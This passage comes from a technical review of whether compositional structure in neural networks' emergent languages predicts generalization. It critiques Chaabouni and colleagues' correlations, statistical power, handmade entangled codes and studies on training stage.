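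The control is flawed, however, because messages still had only three positions and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. An attribute with 140 values needs at least two positions, so a code that gives each of two attributes its own positions needs at least four. The larger spaces therefore ruled out such a code, and some of the drop may come from this limit. More recent work supports the general point about data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks learned to generalize across tasks with shared compositional structure as data and model size increased.

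### Four settings out of 141

Within each setting, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated three metrics of compositionality with test accuracy. At least one of the three correlations was significant at the 1% level in only 4 of 141 settings. The correlation was significant for topsim in three settings, for posdis in three and for bosdis in one. With three tests per setting, chance would produce about four such settings, so these four are no evidence of a link.

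They then looked closely at the setting with two attributes of 100 values, three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100. Among languages with more than 98% test accuracy, the scores covered a wide range:

| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Posdis | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Bosdis | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Topsim | 0.11 | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that a language can succeed on random held-out combinations without scoring high on these metrics, since one accurate language had a posdis of only 0.02. It is weaker evidence about whether the metrics predict accuracy, because accuracies between 98% and 100% differ by at most 20 of the 1,000 test objects, which leaves very little variation to predict.

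*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) shows that an easy test can hide differences between training methods. Receivers had to pick the photograph the sender was describing from a set of candidates. With 16 candidates, every training method produced more than 99.7% accuracy. With 1,024, accuracy ranged from 87% to 96%, depending on how many candidates the networks had faced in training. Even on this harder task, topsim didn't correlate with generalization. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt topsim for natural images. Such images don't come with a list of attributes, so the researchers measured distances between them using another network's representations.

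### What ten runs can detect

Failing to find a correlation is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a correlation across ten runs must reach 0.794 to be significant at the 1% level in a two-sided test. With nine runs the threshold is 0.833, and with five even a perfect correlation isn't significant. The analysis excluded pairs that failed to learn the training objects, so any setting with such failures had fewer than ten runs.

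A standard approximation gives the chance of detecting a weaker link. As *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains, it converts a correlation r into a quantity that is roughly normal across samples, with a variance of 1/(N − 3) for N observations:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For ten runs, the standard deviation of z is 1/√7, or 0.38. The threshold of 0.794 corresponds to a z of 1.08, and a true correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a z of 0.55. The sample must therefore land 1.4 standard deviations above the true value to count as significant, which happens about 8% of the time. The approximation is rough for so few runs, but the same steps give an idea of what the whole experiment could detect with one metric:

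| True correlation | Chance of detection in one setting | Expected detections in 141 settings | Expected detections in 72 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 11 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 28% | 40 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 85% | 120 | 61 |

The last column is there because 69 of the 141 settings had fewer than 625 possible objects, and no language generalized in spaces that small. If every pair fails, there is no difference in generalization for structure to predict. Some test sets were also tiny. A space of 25 objects leaves two or three for testing, so accuracy can take only three or four values.

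The experiment rules out a strong link. If the true correlation were 0.7 in the 72 larger settings, each metric should have been significant in about 21 of them, but none was significant in more than three. A correlation of 0.5 is harder to exclude. It would produce about six significant results per metric in the larger settings, but three or fewer would still occur about one time in six, or more often if some settings had fewer than ten runs. Andreas found correlations of about this strength, 0.5 to 0.6, between TRE and the generalization gap, using 100 runs in a single setting.

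The timing of the measurement may matter too. Conklin found that regularity correlates strongly with generalization early in training, but that the correlation disappears once languages are regular enough to generalize reliably. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed only fully trained pairs, the stage at which Conklin no longer found a correlation.

### Whether structure is sufficient

In their main setting, Chaabouni and colleagues never saw a highly compositional language with low accuracy. Across all settings, test accuracy was above 80% for 90% of the languages that scored above 0.5 on posdis, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. They use the posdis figure to claim that the strictest form of compositionality is sufficient for generalization.

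These shares are hard to interpret because they combine settings with very different object spaces. Topsim tends to be higher in small channels, and the researchers used the smallest channels only with small object spaces, since a channel needs at least one message per object. Many of the languages with high topsim therefore probably came from small spaces, where hardly any languages generalize. That would explain the 11% even if high topsim doesn't hurt generalization.

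The 90% figure for posdis has a related problem because Chaabouni and colleagues don't give a baseline, the matching share for languages with a posdis below 0.5. If most of those also passed 80%, a high posdis would add little information. In the main setting, at least some languages with a posdis near zero scored far above 80%.

Even taken at face value, a 90% success rate means that high posdis usually goes with good generalization but doesn't guarantee it. That rate also applies mostly to codes with moderate structure, since no metric came close to its maximum of 1 in the main setting. The result also depends on the test, since pairs with relatively compositional messages often failed on Auersperger and Pecina's harder split.

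The absence of languages with high structure and low accuracy is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of correlation. If low-scoring languages vary in accuracy while high-scoring ones are all accurate, structure and accuracy should correlate at least weakly. Ten runs would usually be too few to detect such a correlation.

### How two generalizing languages work

Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed two languages from the main setting to see how a code can generalize without a perfect structure score. Both had more than 99% test accuracy, but one had a posdis of 0.70, close to the highest in that setting, and the other had 0.05.

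The researchers shuffled the symbols in chosen positions across messages, so that those positions no longer carried information about the object. They then gave the altered messages to the trained receiver. The table shows the percentage of attributes and whole objects that the receiver still recovered. Blind guessing would get an attribute's value right about 1% of the time.

| Positions left intact | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Both |
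|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third only | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Second and third | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| First and third | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| First and second | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

In the language with a posdis of 0.70, the third symbol mostly names the first attribute and the second symbol the second attribute. These two symbols are enough to recover 61% of objects, as expected if they worked independently (0.89 × 0.69 is about 0.61). But both are sometimes ambiguous. The sender uses only 98 different symbols in the third position and 96 in the second, so it can't give each of the 100 values its own symbol.

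The first symbol resolves the ambiguity. It is almost useless alone, but adding it to the third symbol raises accuracy on the first attribute from 89% to 100%, and adding it to the second raises accuracy on the second attribute from 68% to 100%. It is also more informative about an attribute when that attribute's main symbol is unusually ambiguous. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement" and compare it to words with several meanings, which people understand from context.

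This language is a poor example of generalization without compositionality. It has a main position for each attribute, and its posdis is below 1 largely because the third position helps encode both attributes.

The other language is a better example. No symbol alone identifies either attribute more than 8% of the time, and two intact symbols recover at most 8% of whole objects. Rearranging the symbols within each message reduces accuracy on whole objects to zero, so their order matters. Every position carries between 37% and 47% of the information a receiver would need to identify each attribute.

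But the code can't be arbitrary, because the receiver correctly decoded more than 99% of the messages about the 1,000 test objects, which neither network had seen. The sender must have extended some regular pattern to the new objects, and the receiver must have learned to read it. The shuffling results show that this pattern spreads each attribute over several symbols, but not whether it follows a compact rule, like the exclusive-or code for the lamps, or a looser set of regularities.

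The channel may also have encouraged imperfect codes. When objects had two attributes with 100 values each, two-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 100 had exactly enough room for a perfect code, and no run learned even the training objects. In spaces of 625 objects or more, the smallest channel in which pairs succeeded had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects. The successful senders therefore always had room for symbols with overlapping meanings.

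### New receivers

Structure did predict success when Chaabouni and colleagues gave the languages to new receivers. For each of several channel sizes, they trained 30 sender-receiver pairs on objects with two attributes of 100 values each, and kept the pairs with a test accuracy of at least 80%. They then froze each sender so that its language could not change, and trained three new receivers from scratch on that language. They measured learning speed as the area under the curve of training accuracy over time. Once a receiver had learned the training objects, they tested it on the held-out ones.

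They repeated this with three kinds of receiver: a GRU of the original size, a GRU with a tenth of the memory, and a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once. For three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100, the Spearman correlations were:

| New receiver | Structure and learning speed | Structure and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 units | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
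| GRU, 50 units | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Feed-forward, 500 units | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Each range covers posdis, bosdis and topsim, which gave nearly identical results. This is surprising because posdis and topsim had a correlation of only 0.08 across all of the study's successful runs. If two scores each correlate at 0.87 with a third quantity, they must correlate with each other at about 0.5 or more. The metrics therefore largely agreed on how to rank these particular languages, so the experiment can't show which metric matters.

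The significance tests look too lenient. Chaabouni and colleagues report correlations as low as 0.27 as significant at the 1% level, while the critical value in the University of York table is 0.331 even with 60 observations. They must have counted the three receivers of each language separately, for up to 90 observations. But receivers of the same language aren't independent evidence about the effect of its structure. With 30 independent languages, the threshold would be 0.467. The feed-forward network's correlations with learning speed are below that, and every other correlation in their table is above it.

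The link was weaker for long messages. With twelve symbols and a vocabulary of 50, most correlations weren't significant, and the only significant one for test accuracy was negative, at −0.28. Across all channel sizes, Chaabouni and colleagues report average correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with the learning speed of the largest receiver, but these averages leave out nonsignificant correlations.

Structure could predict the success of new receivers but not of the original ones for at least two reasons. First, a similar experiment with only ten observations would have missed most of the correlations summarised in the table, since only 5 of the 18 would have been significant. Second, the original receiver learns alongside the sender and can adjust to the code's irregularities as they form, while a new receiver has to work out a finished code from examples. If the second explanation is right, a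 structure score measures how easily a new readout can use a code, which can differ from how well the existing readout uses it.

Other experiments support the finding that structured languages are easier to learn. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling showed this for handmade languages in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), and Chaabouni and colleagues later extended the result to languages that networks invented. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023), Galke, Ram and Raviv trained 100 recurrent networks on each of ten languages that groups of people had developed to describe moving shapes. They also gave examples from these languages to GPT-3.5, a large language model. Like human learners, both kinds of model named new scenes more systematically when the language was more structured.

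That last result is partly a product of how it was measured. No correct label existed for the new scenes, so Galke and colleagues scored a learner by how closely differences between its new and old labels followed differences in meaning. A learner that faithfully imitates an irregular language will get a low score. The result shows that networks pick up structure and extend it to new cases, but not that structure makes their answers more accurate.

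A language can also be easy to learn for reasons other than compositionality. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), training that encouraged agents to imitate one another made their languages more conventional, meaning they used fewer symbols more consistently. A new agent needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the least conventional languages and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most conventional ones. Chaabouni and colleagues didn't control structure independently of such features, so their correlations can't separate the effect of recombinable parts from that of having less to learn. Experiments with handmade codes can separate these effects. Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni used such experiments in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) to argue that neither generalization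 nor fast learning depends on compositionality itself.

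## Can a code that is not compositional generalize as well?

A non-compositional code can generalize as well as a compositional one if the task requires the quantities that the code's symbols stand for. Kharitonov and Baroni showed this in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* by writing the sender's languages by hand and training only the receiver. One language was perfectly compositional, while the other carried the same information but mixed the attributes. With each language, the receiver generalized almost perfectly on one task and failed on another.

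Auersperger and Pecina doubt that ordinary networks will, by chance, develop languages compositional enough to affect generalization. This would be a problem for correlation studies such as that of Chaabouni and colleagues. Fixing the language by hand avoids it, because the experimenter can compare the compositional and non-compositional extremes directly.

### Two codes for the same objects

Each object has two attributes with 31 possible values, which can be numbered from 0 to 30. That makes 961 objects. A message is two symbols from a vocabulary of 31. For an object with attributes a and b, the two codes are:

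- **Copying code:** the first symbol is a and the second is b.
- **Entangled code:** the first symbol is a − b and the second is a + b, both modulo 31.

"Modulo 31" means that numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 30 + 1 is 0 and 0 − 1 is 30.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 5. For the object (3, 4), the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, which wraps around to 4, and the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, which wraps around to 2. The message is therefore (4, 2).

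To decode it, a receiver can use the fact that (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b:

1. Add the two symbols: 4 + 2 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. The number whose double is 1 modulo 5 is 3, so a = 3.
2. Subtract the first symbol from the second: 2 − 4 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5. The number whose double is 3 modulo 5 is 4, so b = 4.

Halving works here because doubling the numbers 0 to 4 modulo 5 gives 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, which are all different. With an even modulus, halving is ambiguous. For example, doubling 0 to 3 modulo 4 gives 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the objects (0, 0) and (2, 2) would both get the message (0, 0). Since 31 is odd, every object has its own message in the entangled code, and the two codes use the same 961 messages.

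Kharitonov and Baroni call a code naively compositional if each symbol refers to one element of the input, whatever the other symbols are. The entangled code is as far from this as possible. In the example with modulus 5, a first symbol of 4 fits the objects (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0), so it doesn't narrow down either attribute. Posdis is 1 for the copying code and 0 for the entangled one. With modulus 31, their topsim scores are 1 and −0.07, respectively.

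### Opposite results on two tasks

Each receiver was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Kharitonov and Baroni held out a random fifth of the objects and trained 20 receivers for each combination of code and task. In the copying task, the receiver had to output a and b. In the entangled task, it had to output a − b and a + b modulo 31, and in the "linear" task, two other weighted sums of the attributes, also modulo 31.

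| Task | Test accuracy, copying code | Test accuracy, entangled code | Epochs to learn training set, copying code | Epochs, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.97 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| Entangled | 0.06 | 0.97 | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. GRU receivers were slower on the hard pairings, but their test accuracies were all within 0.02 of the LSTM's.

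The symmetry in the table follows from the design. When the entangled task is paired with the entangled code, the right answer is the message itself, as it is when the copying task is paired with the copying code. The receiver never sees the objects, so its problem is the same in both cases. The two mismatched pairings are also equivalent. Both require a sum and a difference modulo 31, and they differ only in the names and order of the outputs, which don't matter to an untrained network. So 0.06 and 0.08 are in effect two measurements of the same quantity.

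The experiment is therefore more a logical demonstration than a discovery about networks. A code is easy to use when the sender has already done most of the receiver's work. Auersperger and Pecina make the same point about an arbitrary scrambling of the inputs. A network can't learn to apply the scrambling to new inputs, but if the sender has already applied it, the receiver only has to copy the result.

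In the abstract, little is special about the copying code, because every code of its kind makes the same number of tasks easy. There are 892,800 reversible ways to turn a pair of numbers modulo 31 into two weighted sums, and each can serve as a code or as a task. For any one of these codes, 1,800 of the tasks (about 1 in 500) are about as easy as copying, because each output depends on a single symbol of the code. The linear task was presumably hard for both codes because it was not among the 1,800 easy tasks for either one.

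None of this means that a code can do without regularity. The entangled code is regular too, since its rule fits on one line.

### Which parts the score uses

Posdis seems to fail badly here, since it gives the entangled code 0 and the code then reaches 97% accuracy. But that score uses a and b as the list of parts, while the task asks for a − b and a + b. Changing the list reverses the scores, as it did for the lamp languages, and the scores then match the results:

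| Parts on the list | Posdis, copying code | Posdis, entangled code | Code that generalizes when the task asks for these parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 | Copying |
| a − b and a + b | 0 | 1 | Entangled |

So the experiment shows that the right list of parts depends on the task, not that structure is irrelevant to generalization. That list is hard to choose for a network that will face tasks nobody has specified yet.

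### Rotated coordinates

Even with the right parts, a low score doesn't always mean poor generalization. In their second experiment, Kharitonov and Baroni used points inside a circle of radius 1 instead of objects with attributes. One code sent each point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, rounded to a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The other rotated the plane by 45 degrees first. In both cases, they trained an LSTM on 1,000 points to output the original coordinates as numbers and tested it on 1,000 new points, with ten runs per code.

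Both codes had nearly the same learning curves, on the training points and on the new ones. Yet each symbol of the rotated code is equally informative about both coordinates, so its posdis is 0.

The rotation uses sums and differences as the entangled code does, but they no longer wrap around. A point (x, y) becomes the pair (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, so (0.6, 0.2) becomes about (0.28, 0.57). Adding the two new numbers and dividing by √2 gives back 0.6, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back 0.2. Kharitonov and Baroni attribute the result to the receiver's last layer, which is linear and can learn any rotation of the right outputs equally easily.

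Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a more general account of why wrapping around matters. They analysed kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and learn only a linear readout. Such models approximate neural networks under some conditions. If the input has two parts, such as two symbols, and the representation reflects only how many parts two inputs share, the output for a new combination always has the form:

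output = (a value for the first part) + (a value for the second part)

The model can still fit any training set, because it can also learn a correction for each pair it has seen, but it has no correction for a new pair. The rotated code passes this test because x is a multiple of the first symbol's value plus a multiple of the second's.

Modular arithmetic fails this test. The simplest example is the difference between two lamps modulo 2, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two situations in which the lamps differ use the same four values (left off, left on, right off, right on) as the two in which they match. A kernel model that adds up a contribution from each value must therefore produce the same total output for both pairs of situations, but the correct totals are 2 and 0. An LSTM isn't a kernel model, but its successes and failures in these experiments fit the same pattern.

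### What the receiver can decode

The handmade codes that Korbak and colleagues scored included an entangled one and a rotated one. TRE detected the structure in both, but the LSTM receiver they trained to name the colour and shape from the messages generalized poorly with both. Their rotated code used ordinary sums and differences, as in the coordinates experiment, so the rotation alone can't explain the failure. One difference is that their receiver chose among separate categories, while the one in the coordinates experiment estimated numbers. Korbak and colleagues suggest that their receiver lacked capacity, and that such codes need a larger receiver or one with more suitable built-in tendencies.

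Training also matters. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Rangamani (2025) trained a simple recurrent network to add two numbers modulo 113. After training on a random 30% of the pairs, the network added the rest correctly. It represents each number as a set of angles and adds them, so the sums wrap around automatically. Rangamani used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Kharitonov and Baroni do not list among their settings. He also used about 3,800 training pairs, compared with fewer than 800 in their experiment.

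Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that networks that still behave like kernel models, as they do early in training, can't generalize on modular addition without seeing a fixed share of all possible pairs, however large the modulus. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the required share shrinks as the modulus grows. The accuracy of 0.08 therefore depends on the particular receiver and training method as well as the entangled code. A receiver that had already learned modular arithmetic might do well with either code.

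How easily a network learns a code also depends on its architecture. In *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, Perkins (2021) started with codes that join one "word" per attribute and transformed them in several ways. One transformation replaced each symbol with the running total of the symbols, modulo the vocabulary size. This code scored low on the usual metrics, and people who learned it from examples got only 2% of new combinations right, even with words based on English. A two-layer LSTM took 4.6 times as long to learn to produce this code as to learn the original, and a two-layer feed-forward network took more than 20 times as long.

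People did much better, at 70%, on a code that moved whole words around depending on the value of the last attribute. Perkins proposes that the metrics detect what people recognise as compositional, and that this is why the metrics don't correlate with generalization in networks. The evidence is indirect, because the network experiments measured how fast the networks learned, not how well they handled new combinations.

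### Do real tasks depend on the parts people name?

Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and good generalization, since the emphasis on compositionality may come from a human-centred bias. Auersperger and Pecina agree that nothing is special about a compositional language in isolation from the task, but they reject dropping compositionality as a goal. They think the factors that people and animals pick out recur in many situations and matter for many tasks. For example, languages have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing", because a word for water is more useful.

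The reply is plausible, and if it is right, the copying code is the better choice for a sender that doesn't know how its messages will be used. But it depends on which tasks are common, and some ordinary tasks are exceptions. For example, a driver deciding whether to brake needs the distance between two cars more than the position of either.

Even when a task depends on named parts, a code that separates them doesn't always help. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, compared representations that keep factors separate with versions that mix them linearly and reversibly. An ordinary linear readout fitted to the same data makes identical predictions from both. In their simulation, separate factors gave a clear advantage only when the task used few of the factors, the readout was penalised for using many inputs, and training examples were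 scarce. A readout limited to a few inputs can pick out a separate factor, but not one spread over many inputs.

Experiments on real tabular data test both claims. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) took datasets whose columns have individual meanings, such as age and weight, and applied random rotations, which mixed the columns together without losing information. Decision-tree models, which split the data on one column at a time, were more accurate than neural networks on the original columns but less accurate after rotation. Rotation did not affect one of the networks, a ResNet.

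This partly supports Auersperger and Pecina. The trees lost their lead when the columns were randomly blended, so the original columns were better suited to these tasks. But the ResNet did not benefit from the original columns, so a score for how well the columns match named parts would not have predicted its accuracy. These tests also used familiar kinds of data, so they did not measure generalization to new combinations.

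A similar test for codes would start with a broad set of real tasks, chosen without looking at the codes. Researchers would freeze several senders whose messages carry the same information. In some codes each symbol would stand for one named part, and in others each symbol would mix several parts. They would then train new receivers of several kinds on every task, with limited data, and test them on new combinations. If the reply is right, receivers should do better with the named-part codes on most tasks, and this should hold for most kinds of receiver.

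*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* partly addresses this question. New receivers learned from a frozen sender (posdis 0.92) whose messages described the elasticity and friction of objects. They reached 82% accuracy on held-out cases of the original task, which compares the same property in two objects, and 90% on a new task that combines different properties. But the experimenters defined both tasks in terms of properties that the symbols already encoded, which favours the compositional code. Galke and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question either, because their least structured languages gave similar scenes unrelated labels. They therefore compared regular languages with irregular ones, not a code that names each part separately with one that mixes the parts just as regularly.

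## Why did later studies of emergent languages find a link?

Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation between compositionality and generalization, but several later studies found one. The later researchers changed the test, the networks, the number of runs and the stage of training at which they measured the languages. The number of runs probably explains much of the difference, since the clearest correlations come from experiments that trained 30 and 80 sender-receiver pairs on a single game. Harder test data is a less convincing explanation, because compositionality did not predict generalization on some hard tests.

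### A value the networks had rarely seen

Auersperger and Pecina changed both the test and the networks. As described earlier, their harder test used objects containing the value 0, which had appeared in only three training examples. Their new networks used attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at individual input symbols while it writes each output symbol. They chose this design because similar networks had done well on SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands in unfamiliar combinations. They trained 20 pairs of each design, with these average results:

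| | Original design | Design with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary held-out objects | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, objects with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The attention pairs' performance on the rare value varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27. No pair with a low posdis or topsim succeeded on the rare value, and many pairs with fairly high scores failed. They concluded from this that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient.

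The evidence that compositionality is necessary for generalization is weaker than it looks, because the low-scoring languages came mostly from a design that did poorly on this test whatever language it used. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina gave each receiver hand-designed messages in which every value had a fixed word of one or two symbols. The attention receiver decoded the rare value perfectly, but the original receiver averaged only 44%. Reducing its memory from 500 units to 100 raised this to 81%. The original pairs might therefore have failed the full game even with a perfectly regular language. A fairer test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring languages within the attention design, but few of its languages scored low.

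Auersperger and Pecina also computed the structure scores on the messages for the test objects. The scores therefore describe how the sender handled the rare value, and could not have been a forecast based on familiar objects. Scoring the test objects also lowers the highest possible posdis. Each of the 196 test objects has exactly one attribute equal to 0, so a symbol for the first attribute also shows whether the second is 0. This overlap accounts for 1 bit of the symbol's 4.3 bits of entropy, so even a code that copies both attributes would get a posdis of only about 0.77. The attention pairs' average of 0.71 was close to this limit.

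The evidence against sufficiency has a different problem. Accuracy on the rare value clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1. Auersperger and Pecina inspected the messages and found that most pairs handled the other values correctly but consistently replaced 0 in a given position with the same wrong value, regardless of the other attribute. Half the test objects have 0 in the first position and half in the second, so a pair that made this mistake in one position scored about 0.5, and a pair that made it in both scored about 0.

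These pairs could still combine parts, but they had confused one part with another, just as a child who calls every zebra a horse can still use "horse" in new sentences. This supports the earlier doubt about the test, since most failures came from a poorly learned part rather than an inability to recombine familiar ones.

### Scattered and clustered gaps

If hard tests generally revealed the value of structure, the correlation between structure and generalization should get stronger as the test gets harder. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (Denamganaï and Walker) found some evidence of the opposite. In its experiments, a sender described a picture of a heart, and a receiver had to pick that picture out of 64. The hearts varied in horizontal and vertical position, and in some versions also in rotation and size.

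For each attribute, Denamganaï and Walker marked half of the values. They held out every picture that combined two or more marked values, so every value still appeared in training. The marked values alternated with the others in the "interpolation" tests and were the first half of the range in the "extrapolation" tests. On an eight-by-eight grid of positions, the interpolation tests leave 16 isolated gaps, while the extrapolation tests remove a whole four-by-four corner. A network might fill an isolated gap by treating it like its neighbours, but this is much harder in the middle of an empty corner.

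They measured topsim on the training pictures, so it was a real forecast of accuracy on the held-out ones. Across all 60 pairs, the Spearman correlation was 0.14, which was not significant. The six tests gave different results:

| Number of attributes | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.50 |

With ten pairs per test, only the correlation of 0.81 was significant. The correlations average 0.57 for interpolation and 0.07 for extrapolation, using the z conversion from the discussion of the 2020 study. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

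On the extrapolation tests, topsim was also clearly lower on the held-out pictures than on the training pictures, while on the interpolation tests the median difference was zero. The senders used their codes less regularly in the empty corner than elsewhere. This may help explain the weaker link on the extrapolation tests, because a score from familiar inputs can't predict success if the code changes on new ones.

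### How pooling creates and hides correlations

Each correlation in the York study combines ten pairs that played under two different conditions. Five pairs had a narrow channel, with nine symbols and one message position per attribute. The other five had a wide channel, with 100 symbols and up to 20 positions. Denamganaï and Walker found that wide channels tended to improve both topsim and generalization. Combining the two groups can therefore produce a positive correlation even if structure makes no difference to generalization within either group.

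An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Each row describes three runs with one type of channel:

| Example | Channel | Topsim | Accuracy (%) | Correlation within the channel | Correlation over all six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling creates a link | Narrow | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 40, 30, 20 | −1 | 0.54 |
| | Wide | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 90, 80, 70 | −1 | |
| Pooling hides a link | Narrow | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 70, 80, 90 | 1 | −0.54 |
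| | Wide | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 20, 30, 40 | 1 | |

In the first example, languages with higher topsim have lower accuracy within each channel, but the pooled correlation is positive because the wide channel raises both topsim and accuracy. In the second, higher topsim perfectly predicts higher accuracy within each channel, but the pooled correlation is negative because the wide channel raises topsim and lowers accuracy.

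Both effects may be present in the York data. The correlation averages 0.34 within the six tests but is 0.14 across all 60 pairs, so pooling the tests seems to have hidden part of a link. Pooling the two channels may have created part of the link. Separating the pairs by both test and channel would leave five in each group, far too few to measure a correlation.

### Many runs of one game

Training many pairs on one game is a cleaner design. In *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023) trained 30 pairs to describe objects with six attributes of ten values each, using messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They mainly studied how new networks copy an existing language, but an appendix also compares structure with generalization.

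The 30 pairs trained on only 5,315 objects, which left out one value of each attribute, and were then tested on new objects. The "in-distribution" test used new combinations of the familiar values, and the "zero-shot" test used objects in which one attribute had its unseen value. Topsim's Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.81 on the zero-shot test. On the in-distribution test, it was 0.83 in the text of the paper and 0.81 in its table. The in-distribution test is closer to what this report calls compositional generalization, because all of its attribute values occurred in training.

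Accuracy varied much more in these tests than in the random split of the 2020 study, where many languages were above 98%. The pairs saw only 1% of the available combinations in training, so on average they described just 57% of the new combinations completely correctly, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Accuracy on familiar objects correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on new combinations and at 0.57 with topsim. Holding accuracy on familiar objects constant still leaves a correlation of about 0.7 between topsim and accuracy on new combinations, so the link is not simply due to some pairs having learned the game better.

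However, the size of the correlation depends heavily on the metric. On the in-distribution test, bosdis had a correlation of 0.74, but posdis had only 0.29, which was not significant. Cheng and colleagues focused on topsim partly because it predicted generalization best, and choosing the best of several metrics tends to exaggerate how well it predicts. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) gives another reason not to treat topsim as the standard. It describes a method for extracting the smallest meaningful units from emergent languages. Most units carried a single piece of meaning, which suggests compositionality, but the amount of meaning per unit had no obvious relationship with topsim.

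Two details of the training also leave some doubt about the correlation. Cheng and colleagues averaged each of the 30 performances over five random seeds, which reduces chance variation, so single runs might show a weaker correlation. They also list five strengths for a training term that encourages exploration, without saying whether all 30 pairs used the same one. If the strengths differed, some of the correlation could come from pooling pairs that were trained differently.

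*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* found a weaker correlation in a larger sample, 80 runs of a game in which networks describe the elasticity and friction of objects. Topsim correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on unseen combinations of the two properties, and the correlation for posdis was similar. Posdis was above 0.4 in 43 runs and below 0.3 in the rest, so the correlation may reflect a difference between two kinds of language more than a steady benefit from each small increase in structure.

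A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy. It is easy to detect with 80 runs, but Chaabouni and colleagues would usually have missed a link of this strength in their settings with ten runs.

### Early and late in training

The stage of training may also matter. *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (Conklin and Smith, 2023) trained senders and receivers to communicate about simple sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood". There were 25 options each for the subject, verb and object, which gave 15,625 sentences. Messages had up to six letters from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith used 60% of the sentences for training, 10% for validation, a random 10% for an easy test and 20% for a harder one. They chose the harder test set to maximize compound divergence, which keeps the parts familiar but makes their combinations as new as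 possible.

They trained 20 pairs at each of three network sizes and tracked regularity and accuracy throughout training. For the small networks, they fitted a regression to every stretch of 100 epochs. Early in training, pairs with more regular languages were more accurate on the harder test. This held for all four of their measures of variation, and for topsim and posdis. Later in training, the link faded. The results for the random test were almost identical, so in this experiment the link depended on the stage of training rather than the difficulty of the test.

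The regression gives each run its own baseline and its own trend, so it largely tests whether a run generalizes better at moments when its language is more regular. The 2020 study by Chaabouni and colleagues instead compared finished runs with one another. Networks tend to improve at everything early in training, and the regression has no term for a trend that all runs share, so some of the early relationship may reflect general progress.

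Plots of the 20 runs at single points in training come closer to comparing the runs with each other. At epoch 100, runs with high entanglement (two roles, such as subject and verb, sharing the same message positions) had much lower accuracy. By epoch 500, the points were scattered. Conklin notes that someone who looked only at the end of training could easily conclude that regularity and generalization were unrelated.

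Conklin and Smith argue that a language has to be regular enough for the task, and that further regularity adds little. This explanation is plausible for the random test, but so is a ceiling effect, since average accuracy had reached about 97.5%.

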